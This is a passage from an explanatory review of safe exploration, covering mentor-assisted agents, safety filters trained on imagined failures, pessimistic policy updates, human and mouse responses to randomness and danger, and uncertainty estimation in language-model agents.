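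This applies to Inq, among others, an agent from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) that explores more readily the more it expects to learn. Inq correctly separates information from noise, but that doesn't protect it. Cohen and colleagues' conclusion holds for Inq and two other known agents of this type even without the assumption about maximal reward.

The theorem applies in the limit and gives no time by which the disaster must happen. "Incapacitated" also covers some harmless cases, such as an agent that can't destroy itself because it is in a well-padded room. But the proof does show that we can't require an agent to explore every possibility and also expect it to avoid an accessible danger.

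An agent that chooses actions only by their expected reward can stop exploring. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing before some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else never gives any reward. Early on, the agent should try the uncertain action because trying it is worth 0.5875. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, another try is worth at most 0.455, so it takes the 0.5 instead. It may never get the higher reward, but Cohen and colleagues think giving up is reasonable.

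### Asking for help

Mentee, the agent proposed by Cohen and colleagues, leaves exploration to a mentor. It is more likely to hand over control for a while when it expects to learn a lot, and otherwise it does what its current beliefs recommend. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of handing over tends to zero and that Mentee's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. They assume that Mentee assigns some prior probability to the true environment and to the mentor's true policy, and that it gives little weight to the very distant future. The proof gives no rate of convergence. Relying on the mentor makes only the exploration safe, so Mentee could still enter a trap while acting on a mistaken belief.

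Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than both the mentor and three agents that explored on their own until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) give rates for how much help an agent needs. In their setting, each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to keep the product of these chances as high as a mentor would. The agent never observes the chances; it learns only what the mentor would do, and only when it asks.

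The first proof shows that if an agent asks its mentor for help on a share of steps that shrinks to zero, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action. The agent never asks about most of them, so it has to guess, and the small risks from its wrong guesses add up.

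The positive result needs two assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. And advice must carry over between similar states:

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance between s and s′

Here μ(s, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe in state s, m(s) is the mentor's action in s, and L is a constant. In words, following the mentor's advice for a nearby state lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe only slightly, if at all.

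In 2025, Plaut and colleagues turned this into a general recipe. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent then finds the nearest stored state in which the mentor chose that same action. If it is too far away, the agent asks, and otherwise it goes ahead. Over T steps in a state space with n dimensions, their bounds are, up to constants:

added risk of catastrophe ≤ T^(−1/(2n+2)) × log T

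number of questions ≤ T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

(These leave out factors for how hard the mentor's policy is to learn and how widely the states are spread.) Both the added risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question go to zero as T grows. Plaut and colleagues then show that, in environments with irreversible transitions and infinitely many states, any agent that avoids catastrophe in this sense also earns almost as much reward as the mentor. The shortfall in reward and the number of questions both grow more slowly than T.

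The rates are slow, though. Ignoring the constants, over a million steps the agent may ask on up to 3% of steps if states have one dimension, 53% with ten dimensions, and 93% with a hundred. These are worst-case bounds, and real tasks may be much easier, but the bounds guarantee very little for a robot with many sensors.

This agent treats a state as unfamiliar when it is far from the states where it received advice, and doesn't estimate environmental risk or model uncertainty. Because it doesn't learn from outcomes, random outcomes can't attract it, but it also can't discover for itself that a corridor is safer than the mentor believes. Its safety depends on how distance is measured. If two states look alike but the safe action in one is fatal in the other, the agent won't ask the mentor before acting.

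Help can also come after an agent has entered an irreversible state. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) train robots to detect and avoid states like the one in which a robot arm has pushed an object off the table. The robots call a person if they enter such a state anyway. This works when "irreversible" means only that the robot can't recover on its own, but not when the robot has destroyed itself.

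### A safety filter trained on imagined failures

An agent can also learn from failures in a learned dynamics model instead of in the real environment. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, Dyna-SAuR. The agent practices in its model, and a safety filter corrects its actions in the real environment.

An imagined failure is informative only where the model is accurate. Dyna-SAuR uses an ensemble of seven networks to decide where its model is accurate. At each simulated step, it draws one outcome of the noise and measures the remaining uncertainty about the next state as an entropy. This uncertainty comes from disagreement among the networks. If the entropy is below a threshold, the state and action belong to the "sufficiently certain set". This set could include a windy bridge that the agent knows well, but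 not a calm one it has never crossed.

The filter divides the actions in each state into allowed and forbidden ones. If the agent chooses a forbidden action, the filter substitutes the nearest allowed one. The filter is a reinforcement learning agent that trains only in the model. It receives a reward of 1 for each step on which the simulated robot is safe and the model's uncertainty is low, and a penalty of 100 when either condition fails. The penalty for entering a region where the model's uncertainty is high is therefore the same as for crashing. A small penalty for strictness keeps the filter from forbidding everything.

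Because the filter looks ahead, it can also learn to avoid states that are safe now but lead inevitably to unsafe ones, such as a car rolling down a slope too steep for its engine. The program retrains the model on the new data after every 40,000 real steps. The certain set then tends to grow, so the next filter can allow more.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks, with ten runs each. In CartPole, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a goal near the end of its track without dropping it or running off. In Walker, a two-legged robot had to walk without falling or jumping too high. They compared it with three other methods:

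| Method | How it handles safety | Failures compared with Dyna-SAuR |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Keeps average failures within a budget | At least 100 times as many |
| DH-RL | Learns a similar filter by acting in the environment | At least 100 times as many |
| Infoprop-Dyna | Has a similar model but no safety mechanism | At least 100 times as many |

On CartPole, Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per run and earned more reward than the other two safe methods. On Walker, it earned about as much as PPO-Lagrangian. Infoprop-Dyna earned the most on both tasks.

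The failure count, however, excludes failures during data collection for Dyna-SAuR's first model, which took 30,000 steps for CartPole and 4 million for Walker. Eisele and colleagues collected these data with a stabilizing controller and many random actions, without safety constraints. The Walker data alone equal 100 later rounds of learning. The comparison with the other methods is still reasonably fair, since PPO-Lagrangian and DH-RL got as many uncounted steps and Infoprop-Dyna got the same data. But the results show only that an agent can extend existing knowledge with very few failures, not that it can start safely in an unknown environment.

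On a grid of CartPole states, every prediction inside the certain set had an error below 0.01, and the region where the model was accurate was considerably larger than the set. In Walker, the set grew less and performance stagnated. Eisele and colleagues tested the effect of removing several parts of the method one at a time, but they didn't remove the certainty requirement. It is therefore unclear how many failures it prevented, or whether limiting the total spread of the forecast would have worked as well.

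The uncertainty from a rare hazard could also fall below an entropy threshold. On the first step, the total model uncertainty about corridor B is 0.0042 nats, less than 1% of the uncertainty about coin B. A threshold high enough to allow small errors in position might well allow this much uncertainty too.

### A pessimistic policy update

*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) changes how an agent learns from past experience, without using a dynamics model or a filter. A standard method adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction that seems to improve performance most. SHAPO first shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that makes performance worse, works out the best adjustment from there, and applies it to the original policy.

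Mani and colleagues interpret the shift as caution about model uncertainty in the policy itself. If the uncertainty about the parameters is normally distributed and narrows as the number of independent samples, n, grows, the shifted policy is the most plausible one among the worst fraction α of cases. The size of the shift, δ, is then z²/(2n), where z is the standard normal value that cuts off that fraction.

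They also work out the effect on a simple policy whose actions follow a bell curve. With δ at 0.005, a harmful action three standard deviations from the usual one counts about 30% more in the update than it normally would, and an equally rare good action counts about 24% less. The agent therefore learns more quickly from rare disasters than from rare successes.

In practice δ stays fixed, so the agent becomes more pessimistic as it learns, even though its uncertainty should be shrinking. With δ at 0.005, the agent plans for the worst 16% of cases after a hundred independent samples and the worst 0.08% after a thousand. A version that held α constant also beat the standard update, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on following the theory closely.

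Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to four existing safe learning methods and tested them on two navigation tasks with hazards and two walking robots, with five runs each. One of the four methods doesn't apply to the walking tasks. SHAPO improved safety, reward or both in every case and reduced the number of episodes with very high costs. Using a similar shift only for the network that estimates future reward sometimes made safety worse.

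SHAPO is weak against irreversible traps because the agent has to take a harmful action before the update can give that action more weight. Its agents start with random policies and still fail during training. With Dyna-SAuR, most later failures happen in a model, but the method requires a large dataset and a clear definition of failure. SHAPO suits tasks in which each failure is harmful but the agent can continue afterward. The two methods could probably work together, with SHAPO training the policy and a filter checking its actions.

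### Avoid the unknown, or explore it?

Avoiding the unknown and exploring it are both bad rules for the corridors. An agent following the first rule takes corridor A, while an agent following the second goes to whichever unknown corridor seems most dangerous. The rules conflict because the agent can learn about B only by walking through it. If it had another way to learn about B, it could follow both.

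The agent could use expendable probes to learn how dangerous B is. About 2,900 safe steps by probes would make it 95% sure that the chance of failure in B is below 0.1% per step. The agent would have about a 3% chance of completing those steps itself. A test that stops short of the danger can also help. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice helicopter pilot who stays low enough to always land safely by switching off the engine. The pilot learns how the controls respond, though perhaps little about the wind higher up.

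The agent could also use records of other agents' failures. If earlier robots took 1,000 steps in B and failed 30 times, the agent's estimate rises from 1% to 2.8%. If they failed once, it drops to 0.2%. The records must include the robots that never returned. If only survivors report back, 1,000 recorded steps will contain no failures and the estimate will fall to 0.09%, however dangerous the corridor is.

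Simulation can make such data more useful but can't replace it. A model trained only on safe steps in corridor B has no data from which to predict a failure there, so a filter trained in that model would treat the corridor as harmless. The same problem arises when a bridge has a gap that appears in none of the networks' training data.

The remaining option is supervision, in which a mentor approves or vetoes each step. Cohen and colleagues consider a veto better than Mentee when mentors can recognize a dangerous action as it comes up, because a veto interferes less with an otherwise successful agent. But they point out that a mentor may avoid a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions simply because it would never occur to them, and might not recognize the danger if an agent proposed it. In that case it is safer to let the mentor act in the agent's place.

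## How people and mice respond to randomness and the unknown

The designer of an artificial agent decides whether it seeks disagreement, novelty or surprise, but researchers have to infer from behavior what drives a person or a mouse. In a 2025 experiment, people explored a maze of pictures that contained a kind of noisy TV. In a modeling study from the same year, mice could investigate an unfamiliar object or keep away from it.

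### Fifty pictures in random order

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) designed an environment with 61 states. Each state was a picture on a computer screen, and clicking one of three disks below it brought up the next picture. In each of five episodes, participants had to find a picture of a banknote, which earned them money and ended the episode.

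Six of the pictures formed a path to the money. At each of these, one disk led a step forward and another led to one of two dead ends, from which the participant could get back to the start of the path. The third disk usually did nothing, but at the fourth picture on the path it led to one of 50 other pictures at random. At each of those 50, two disks led to another of them at random, and the remaining disk, always the same one, led back to the path.

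These 50 pictures are the stochastic trap. They held no reward, and a participant could leave with a single click. (Modirshanechi and colleagues use the name "trap states" for the two dead ends, but nothing about those is random.)

The instructions said that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. All three existed, but the path led to the same one except for a chance of about one in a hundred million of reaching either of the others. The researchers randomly chose the value of the reachable goal for each participant. Only participants who found less than 4 francs there had a reason to keep looking for more. The instructions also said that the researchers could not reveal whether the environment was deterministic or stochastic.

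Sixty-three people took part, and the analysis covers 57 of them. The reachable goal was worth 2 francs for 21 people, 3 francs for 19 and 4 francs for 17.

### Novelty, surprise and information gain

Modirshanechi and colleagues considered three drives that might explain how people explore:

novelty = −ln (share of all visits so far that went to this state)

surprise = −ln (forecast probability of this state, given the last state and action)

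information gain = Kullback–Leibler divergence between the forecast before and after the observation

Suppose a participant has made 200 clicks, half of them in the random region. They have seen the fourth picture on the path 20 times and each random picture about twice. The path picture has a novelty of −ln 0.1, or 2.3 nats, and a random picture has a novelty of −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats. Once the participant knows the odds, each random picture also brings a surprise of ln 49, or 3.9 nats, while a familiar step along the path brings almost none. The information gain from both kinds of picture fades with experience.

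In the trap that Shyam and colleagues built for MAX, the coin flip stays surprising, but its two states soon become familiar and stop being novel. The 50 pictures stay novel because there are so many of them, and they would be just as novel in a fixed order. The experiment had no fixed-order group, so it can't show that randomness itself attracted people.

To check that the drives predict different behavior, Modirshanechi and colleagues simulated 500 agents of each type that had perfect memory and did not seek money.

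| Agent seeks | Median clicks to the first goal | Share of time in the random region, episodes 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 57 | falls |
| Novelty | 68 | rises |
| Surprise | 74 | rises |
| Nothing (random clicks) | 236 | stays very low |

By the fifth episode, more than half of the surprise-seeking agents failed to leave the random region within 3,000 clicks. The random clickers spent most of their first episode in the dead ends, so a person who spends a lot of time among the 50 pictures is probably not just clicking at random.

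### What people did

During the first episode, participants learned to avoid the dead ends but were drawn to the random region. From the first half of the episode to the second, the share of time they spent in dead ends fell by about 14 percentage points (95% interval: 10 to 19), while the share in the random region rose by about 14 points (7 to 20).

From the second episode on, participants could go straight back to the goal they had found, but they searched longer first when that goal was worth less. The goal's value had a correlation of about −0.49 (−0.67 to −0.27) with the number of clicks and about −0.54 (−0.70 to −0.32) with the share of time in the random region. The 2-franc group searched about as long in the fifth episode as in the second. The data favored no trend over a trend by 3.7 to 1, which is only moderate evidence with 21 people. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept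 visiting the random region, although they had found the best goal.

Most participants had learned the environment's layout. At the end, the researchers gave them 13 pictures on paper, including one from the random region and a new one that didn't belong to the environment, and asked them to draw the links. Thirty of the 57 drew the whole path correctly. Only 28% linked the path to the random picture, but nobody linked the path's fourth picture to the new one. Half of those who drew the link to the random picture had never made that exact move, so they must have inferred it from similar moves.

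### How well novelty explains it

Modirshanechi and colleagues then built a model for each drive, in which the agent weighs that drive against money. A fourth model had no such drive and explored only because it started with a high estimate of its chances of finding money. They fitted each model to two-thirds of the participants, tested its predictions on the rest, and estimated how many people each model described best.

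The novelty model performed far better than the others, with information gain second, and the result was the same within each of the three groups. It predicted more than 40% of clicks in the first episode and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. Overall, it also best reproduced 43 summary statistics of people's behavior. When the researchers generated artificial data from each of the four models, their procedure always identified the model that had produced the data.

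The information-gain model predicted people's choices less well than the novelty model did, even though it allowed for forgetting. Poor memory might have been a simpler explanation, since a forgetful person always has something left to learn. In the models, whenever an agent repeats an action, it first multiplies its old count by a number κ between 0 and 1, then adds the new observation. With κ at 0.9, the count never exceeds 10, so the information gain never fades completely.

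The definition of information gain could matter more. MAX and eFeX measure how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about the odds, while this model measures how much it changes the forecast. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, the next toss yields about 0.005 nats by the first measure but only 0.00005 by the second. The curiosity tested here therefore fades much faster than MAX's. Modirshanechi and colleagues expect, but have not shown, that any measure that vanishes with experience would give the same result.

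The novelty model has 27 adjustable parameters. The researchers describe it as a way to summarize thousands of clicks, and they caution that it may not reflect how people think.

### Was it a mistake to keep looking?

For the 2-franc group, more searching made sense. The instructions correctly stated that better goals existed, and the random region was an obvious place to look. Suppose a 4-franc goal had been hidden there and had come up as often as each of the 50 pictures. A person would have had a 55% chance of missing it in 30 random draws and a 14% chance in 100. Seeing 30 pictures without finding a goal would therefore have been only weak evidence that none was there, and looking at more would have taken only time.

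Modirshanechi and colleagues agree that it was economically rational for this group to continue searching, but they think people searched the random region too much. An ideal learner would have worked out how the region behaves and gradually lost interest. This is true if the learner wants to know how the pictures follow one another, but one who wants to find the 4-franc goal might sensibly take longer to give up.

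The 4-franc group is the better test because hope of a larger prize can't explain their visits, unless they misunderstood the instructions. But the evidence from this group is also the thinnest. The researchers excluded four people as inattentive because they took more than three times their group's average number of clicks. Three of the four came from the 4-franc group, which had started with only 20 people. They may well have been inattentive, but excluding the longest searchers could also understate how long people search without a reason.

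Under this design, people may have doubted that the region was random. They had no assurance either way, and someone who suspects a hidden pattern has a good reason to keep clicking. The drawing test shows that some knew how to get into the region, but not what they believed about the order of the pictures.

Some participants may also have returned to the random region out of habit. To make sure everyone saw it, the researchers assigned the random action to whichever disk a participant clicked first at the fourth picture. Anyone who tended to click the same disk there again would have gone back in without being curious. The models include a general preference for the left, middle or right disk, which should account for some of this effect.

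The finding challenges a common belief that people are immune to noisy TVs. Modirshanechi and colleagues point out that their participants could call up a new picture with each click, rather than passively watching static. This resembles the remote control that caused several artificial agents to fail, and the researchers compare it to endless scrolling on social media.

### When people avoid the unknown

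Other experiments give conflicting results on whether people seek out model uncertainty at all. *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty* describes a task in which people chose among six options whose payoffs changed over time. Their choices were fitted worse by a model that added a bonus for the options a person knew least about than by a model with no bonus.

In that task every choice could win or lose money, so trying an unfamiliar option could cost money. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* removed this cost. Its 194 participants saw tables that each held two decks of colored cards, and had to learn which deck on each table had more cards of a given color. On each turn they picked one of two tables and turned over a card. They earned nothing until a test at the end of the round.

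People usually picked the table they knew less about. But when their combined uncertainty about the two tables exceeded 1.28 nats (two fair coin flips have 1.39), they preferred the one they knew better. This happened on about a fifth of the turns. Choosing the better-known table gave them information more slowly, yet they decided faster and learned no less. The paper attributes this preference to saving mental effort.

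No card could hurt anyone, so this avoidance was not a response to danger. A researcher who saw only the choices on those turns could easily mistake it for caution.

### Mice and an unfamiliar object

The mouse data come from *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction* (Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues, 2022). The researchers let 26 mice get used to an open arena, placed an unfamiliar object in it, and filmed how the mice behaved. The object did no harm and gave no reward.

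In the first ten minutes, every mouse approached the object nose first, with its tail pointing away. Akiti and colleagues interpret this posture as a way of assessing danger. Some mice later relaxed and let their tails come close to the object, while others never did. The differences between mice were quite stable. The time a mouse spent near the object on the first day correlated at 0.87 with its time there on the second day and at 0.66 with its time there on the fourth.

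Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, divided the same mice into three groups:

- Twelve brave mice switched from cautious to confident visits, and later spent less time at the object.
- Five intermediate mice also switched, but their time at the object didn't decline afterward.
- Nine timid mice made only cautious visits throughout.

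Nothing happened to the mice at the object, so their caution must have come from what they expected to happen or from how heavily they weighed it. Shen and Dayan built a model that includes both factors.

### Caution from a prior belief

The model mouse chooses between staying in a safe nest and visiting the object for two, three or four turns. It imagines that a predator might detect it there, and that the danger grows the longer it stays. If θ₂, θ₃ and θ₄ are the chances that each further turn gives it away, the chance of detection during a visit of three turns is:

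h₃ = 1 − (1 − θ₂) × (1 − θ₃)

The mouse doesn't know these chances, so it has a Beta belief about each one, as the agent did about corridor B. Suppose its average estimates are 25% for θ₂ and 20% for θ₃. By these estimates, a two-turn visit has a 25% chance of detection and a three-turn visit has a 40% chance.

These estimates fall more slowly when the belief is firmer. If the belief about θ₂ is Beta(1, 3), ten safe two-turn visits lower the estimate for such a visit from 25% to 7%. The estimate for a three-turn visit also falls, from 40% to 26%, although the mouse has never made one. With the much firmer belief Beta(25, 75), the same ten visits lower the two estimates only to 23% and 38%.

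The mouse can learn about θ₃ only by staying for a third turn. If it thinks the third turn is too dangerous, it always leaves after two, so its estimate of θ₃ never changes. Shen and Dayan call this self-censoring. It is the reverse of the survivors' overoptimism in corridor B.

Curiosity draws the mouse toward the object, running down during visits and slowly refilling. Confident visits use up more curiosity per turn, but the mouse is less likely to escape if a predator detects it. A timid mouse uses up most of its curiosity before its fear has faded, and after that it makes only occasional short visits.

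### Caution from weighing the worst outcomes

The second source of caution is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and a smaller α means more caution.

A trip might have a 10% chance of an attack (worth −10), a 30% chance of finding nothing (worth 0) and a 60% chance of finding food (worth 4). For α = 0.5, the worst half of cases consists of the 10% with an attack, the 30% with nothing and 10 percentage points of the 60% with food. The average over that half is (0.1 × −10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 4) / 0.5, or −1.2. This is the same as an ordinary average with different weights.

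| α | Weight on attack | Weight on nothing | Weight on food | Value of the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 60% | 20% | −1.2 |
| 0.4 | 25% | 75% | 0% | −2.5 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | −10 |

If staying at home is worth 0, a mouse with α = 1 leaves and the other three stay. If all four already know the odds perfectly, more information won't change what they do.

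A mouse with α = 1 would also stay at home if it wrongly believed that the odds were 20%, 60% and 20%. It would value the trip at −1.2, the same as the mouse with α = 0.5 and the right odds. An observer therefore can't tell from one decision whether a mouse is too pessimistic about the odds or gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

In the full model, the two sources differ a little. The mouse is unsure how likely it is to be detected (model uncertainty), but it knows the chance of failing to escape once detected (environmental risk). A pessimistic prior raises only the first, while a low α increases the weight on both.

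### Nine parameters and four or five numbers

Each model mouse has nine parameters. Six describe its beliefs about the predator, one is α, and two set how much curiosity it starts with and how fast that curiosity refills. For each real mouse, a program tried many combinations of values, simulated 100 minutes of behavior with each, and kept the combinations whose behavior best matched the real animal's. It then varied those combinations and repeated the process for up to 30 rounds.

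Timid mice were estimated to have a lower α and firmer beliefs that long visits are dangerous. Brave mice had a higher α and more optimistic beliefs that were easier to change. All three groups started with similar estimates for the shortest visits, between 22% and 28% on average, which fits how cautiously every mouse began.

But the two explanations were partly interchangeable. For a typical timid mouse, a lower α with a more optimistic belief fitted about as well as a higher α with a more pessimistic one. Shen and Dayan could set α to 1 for every mouse and fit the whole range of behavior equally well by varying only the beliefs. Varying only α didn't work, because no single value of α can produce much more fear of the fourth turn than of the third.

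This doesn't show that mice are indifferent to risk. Six parameters for beliefs can fit more patterns than one parameter for α. The match also depended on only four or five numbers per mouse, such as when it switched to confident visits and how long its visits lasted on average. Those numbers probably weren't enough to determine all nine parameters.

Shen and Dayan confirmed the problem by fitting the model to simulated mice with known parameters. The fit recovered the two curiosity parameters well, but not α or the average beliefs.

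The fit for another nine mice shows how this can mislead. These mice already knew the object and met it again in a new place. They soon made confident visits, and their fitted α was higher than that of the brave mice that had met an unfamiliar object. If α is a lasting trait, getting to know an object shouldn't change it. Their higher α may reflect what they had learned rather than their temperament, and Shen and Dayan acknowledge that they can't check this.

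Akiti and colleagues explain the same behavior without a predator model or planning. In their account, a conspicuous new object triggers a default estimate of threat, signaled by dopamine in the tail of the striatum, and the mouse adjusts this estimate by trial and error. When the researchers destroyed the neurons that supply this dopamine, mice made more confident visits. The source of the caution is still unclear, because Shen and Dayan suggest the signal could set either the mouse's belief about the danger or how bad it thinks an attack would be.

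### Telling the two apart

The right kind of experience should separate the pessimistic agent from the risk-averse one, because evidence can correct a belief but not a preference. In a simpler case, each visit is either safe or fatal. One agent has α = 1 and a pessimistic belief, Beta(2, 8). The other has a more optimistic belief, Beta(1, 9), but α = 0.5, which doubles the weight it gives to a fatal visit.

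| Experience | Danger the pessimist acts on | Risk-averse agent's estimate | Danger the risk-averse agent acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 10 safe visits | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 90 safe visits | 2% | 1% | 2% |

The two agents act on the same number at every stage, so they would start equally cautious and lose that caution at the same rate. Doubling the estimated danger makes no difference once the estimate has fallen to zero, and however many safe visits the agents made, their behavior would not distinguish them.

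The object in Akiti and colleagues' experiment was harmless, so the experiment had this weakness too. Shen and Dayan expect that forcing timid mice to stay near the object would make them confident sooner. That would end the self-censoring, but both kinds of mouse could then become bold.

The pessimist and the risk-averse agent behave differently when the danger is real and they survive it. Suppose one visit in ten ends in a harmless but unpleasant puff of air. After hundreds of visits, both agents know the chance is 10%. The pessimist now acts on that figure, while the risk-averse agent still acts as if the chance were 20% and makes fewer visits. Timid mice might never make enough visits to learn the odds, so the experimenter would have to bring them to the object at first.

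Even then, a mouse that makes few visits might dislike air puffs more than others do. Changing the reward could help separate these explanations. A mouse that dislikes the puffs should visit more if the experimenter offers enough food. In the three-outcome example, a mouse with α at 0.4 or below gives the food no weight, so it would stay at home however much food was offered.

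## Language models as exploring agents

Unlike a mouse, a language model can express its confidence as a number. But a single number, even an accurate one, can't show whether the model's uncertainty comes from noise in the environment or from gaps in its own knowledge. The distinction matters because language models now act as agents. A program lets the model call tools, such as a search engine or a database, and adds each result to the text the model reads before its next step. Such an agent explores whenever it tries an unfamiliar tool or source.

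### One network can't disagree with itself

Companies normally deploy a language model as a single large network rather than an ensemble. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that there is then no disagreement to measure, so the entropy split counts all the uncertainty as environmental risk. A model that gives two dates 50% each because it has never come across the event gets the same reading as a model that forecasts a fair coin flip.

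Researchers can instead ask a model the same question many times and measure how much the answers vary. But answers can vary because the model lacks the relevant information, because the outcome is random, or because the program picks each word at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. A setting called temperature controls this last source of variation. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most probable word, so even a model that lacks the relevant information gives much the same answer every time.

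A question may also have several right answers, such as "name an animal that lives in the desert". *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests how this affects uncertainty measures, using 539 questions that each have one version with a single right answer and another with several. It scores 16 measures by how well they rank right answers above wrong ones, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over five models, the measures scored between 0.45 and 0.64 on questions with one right answer and between 0.26 and 0.43 on questions with several. The models' own stated confidence fell most, from 0.61 to 0.26. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a proof of a similar limit. Varied answers, or disagreement in an ensemble, are guaranteed to go along with ignorance only when there is no noise.

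The network may still contain the missing information. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which small classifiers applied to a model's internal activity could distinguish questions a larger model could answer from questions nobody can answer.

### Asking about the next toss

Model uncertainty can also be measured in a single network by how its forecasts change. Language models learn in context, meaning they adapt their predictions to examples in the preceding text without changing their weights. If the text reports that coin B landed heads, a good model should become certain that B's next toss will be heads, whereas the same report about coin A should leave its forecast for A at 50%.

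*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to estimate limits on environmental risk and model uncertainty. For a coin, the method would draw the result of an imagined toss from the model's own forecast, add it to the text, and record the entropy of the next forecast. The average of this entropy over the possible results is an upper limit on the environmental risk, since one toss may not remove all the model's ignorance about the coin. The drop from the original forecast's entropy to this average is a lower limit on the model uncertainty.

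| Coin | Entropy before | Entropy after one imagined toss | Drop | True model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| C | 0.693 | 0.471 | 0.222 | 0.368 |

More imagined tosses would bring the drop for coin C closer to 0.368.

The method assumes that the model updates its beliefs consistently, which language models do only roughly. The order of the examples, for instance, shouldn't matter but does, so Jayasekera and colleagues average over shuffled orders. In their tests, model uncertainty was better than total uncertainty at spotting yes-or-no questions from an unfamiliar dataset in four of six dataset pairings, and worse in the other two.

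They also let the estimates guide exploration. An agent had five buttons, one of which paid out 20 percentage points more often than the others. On each turn, a fixed rule picked the button with the highest value of:

estimated payout rate + α × uncertainty

The language model Qwen2.5-14B supplied both estimates from the record of earlier presses. The uncertainty was either the total variance of the forecast or only the part due to model uncertainty. With total variance, 10% to 80% of runs, depending on the settings, never pressed the best button in their second half, while no runs failed this way with model uncertainty alone.

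The reason is the same as for the coins. If the agent forecasts that a button will give a reward with probability q, the total variance is q(1 − q), whether the agent has pressed it a hundred times or never. The bonus therefore gives the agent no reason to go back to a button it has neglected. It can even lead the agent to choose a worse button. If the best button gives a reward 80% of the time and the others 60%, the variances are 0.16 and 0.24. With α = 5, an agent that knows all the odds scores the best button at 1.6 and the others at 1.8, so it never presses the best button.

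The average losses were less consistent, with model uncertainty doing better in only four of six settings. All the failure rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten runs per setting. A standard rule that counts presses also never failed in this way, and its worst runs beat those of the language model in five of the six settings. The experiment does not show how well a language model explores on its own, because a rule, not the model, chose every button.

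### Curiosity from a network's predictions

In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues at Google trained agents to collect informative data. Their model of the environment was a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. They trained it on records of random actions in many versions of an environment and then froze its weights, so it could learn about a new version only in context.

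To score an observation, they hide it from the network and measure how much worse the network predicts everything that came later:

reward = ln p(later observations, given the full history) − ln p(later observations, given the history without this one)

Hiding a toss of coin A doesn't change the network's prediction loss. If the network has to predict one more toss of coin C, hiding the only earlier toss raises the loss by 0.222 nats on average, the same as the drop in the table. With more later tosses to predict, this increase grows towards the true information gain of 0.368 nats. They also tested a form of learning progress, which measures how much the network's forecast of a result improves once it has seen that result. For coin C, this is ln(0.82/0.5), or 0.495 nats. In settings like the coins, the true information gain always lies between the averages of these two rewards.

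For environments in general, the answer to the title's question is no. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward built from finitely many of the network's predictions equals the information gain in every environment where the next state depends on the current one. In such environments, an observation can help predict what follows without teaching the agent anything lasting. Suppose an agent knows the 50-state chain perfectly and is in its trap, state 0. A coin flip decides whether it stays there or moves to state 1, and it then takes the action that leads right from state 1. Without the result of the flip, the network can't predict whether the agent will end up in state 2 or still be in state 0 or 1. Hiding the flip raises the network's prediction loss by ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The agent earns that much for every flip, the same as for the first toss of coin B, so the reward recreates the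 stochastic trap.

The answer is yes when each result depends only on the action and the unknown facts, as in a series of separate experiments. The reward then approaches the true information gain as the record grows longer. They tested three environments of this kind:

| Environment | What the agent has to learn | Trials | Source of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | The height of a smooth random surface | 26 | Every other tile of an 8 × 8 checkerboard gives very noisy readings |
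| Mastermind | A secret code of seven pegs in six colors | 8 | Pegs of one color, which the agent doesn't know, change to random colors before scoring |
| Alchemy | How six potions transform 108 kinds of stone | 5 | One kind of stone, which the agent doesn't know, gives random results |

Agents rewarded for surprise did well in Mastermind and Alchemy without noise, but did worse than random agents in all three noisy environments. On the tiled surface, their test results got worse during training even as their reward rose. By the formulas for normally distributed noise, a first reading of a noisy tile gives 2.31 nats of surprise but only 0.09 nats of information, while a first reading of a quiet tile gives 1.42 nats of surprise. Agents remained effective despite the noise when they were rewarded for learning progress or when their reward was computed by hiding observations. On the tiled surface,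 these agents matched one whose reward was the test score.

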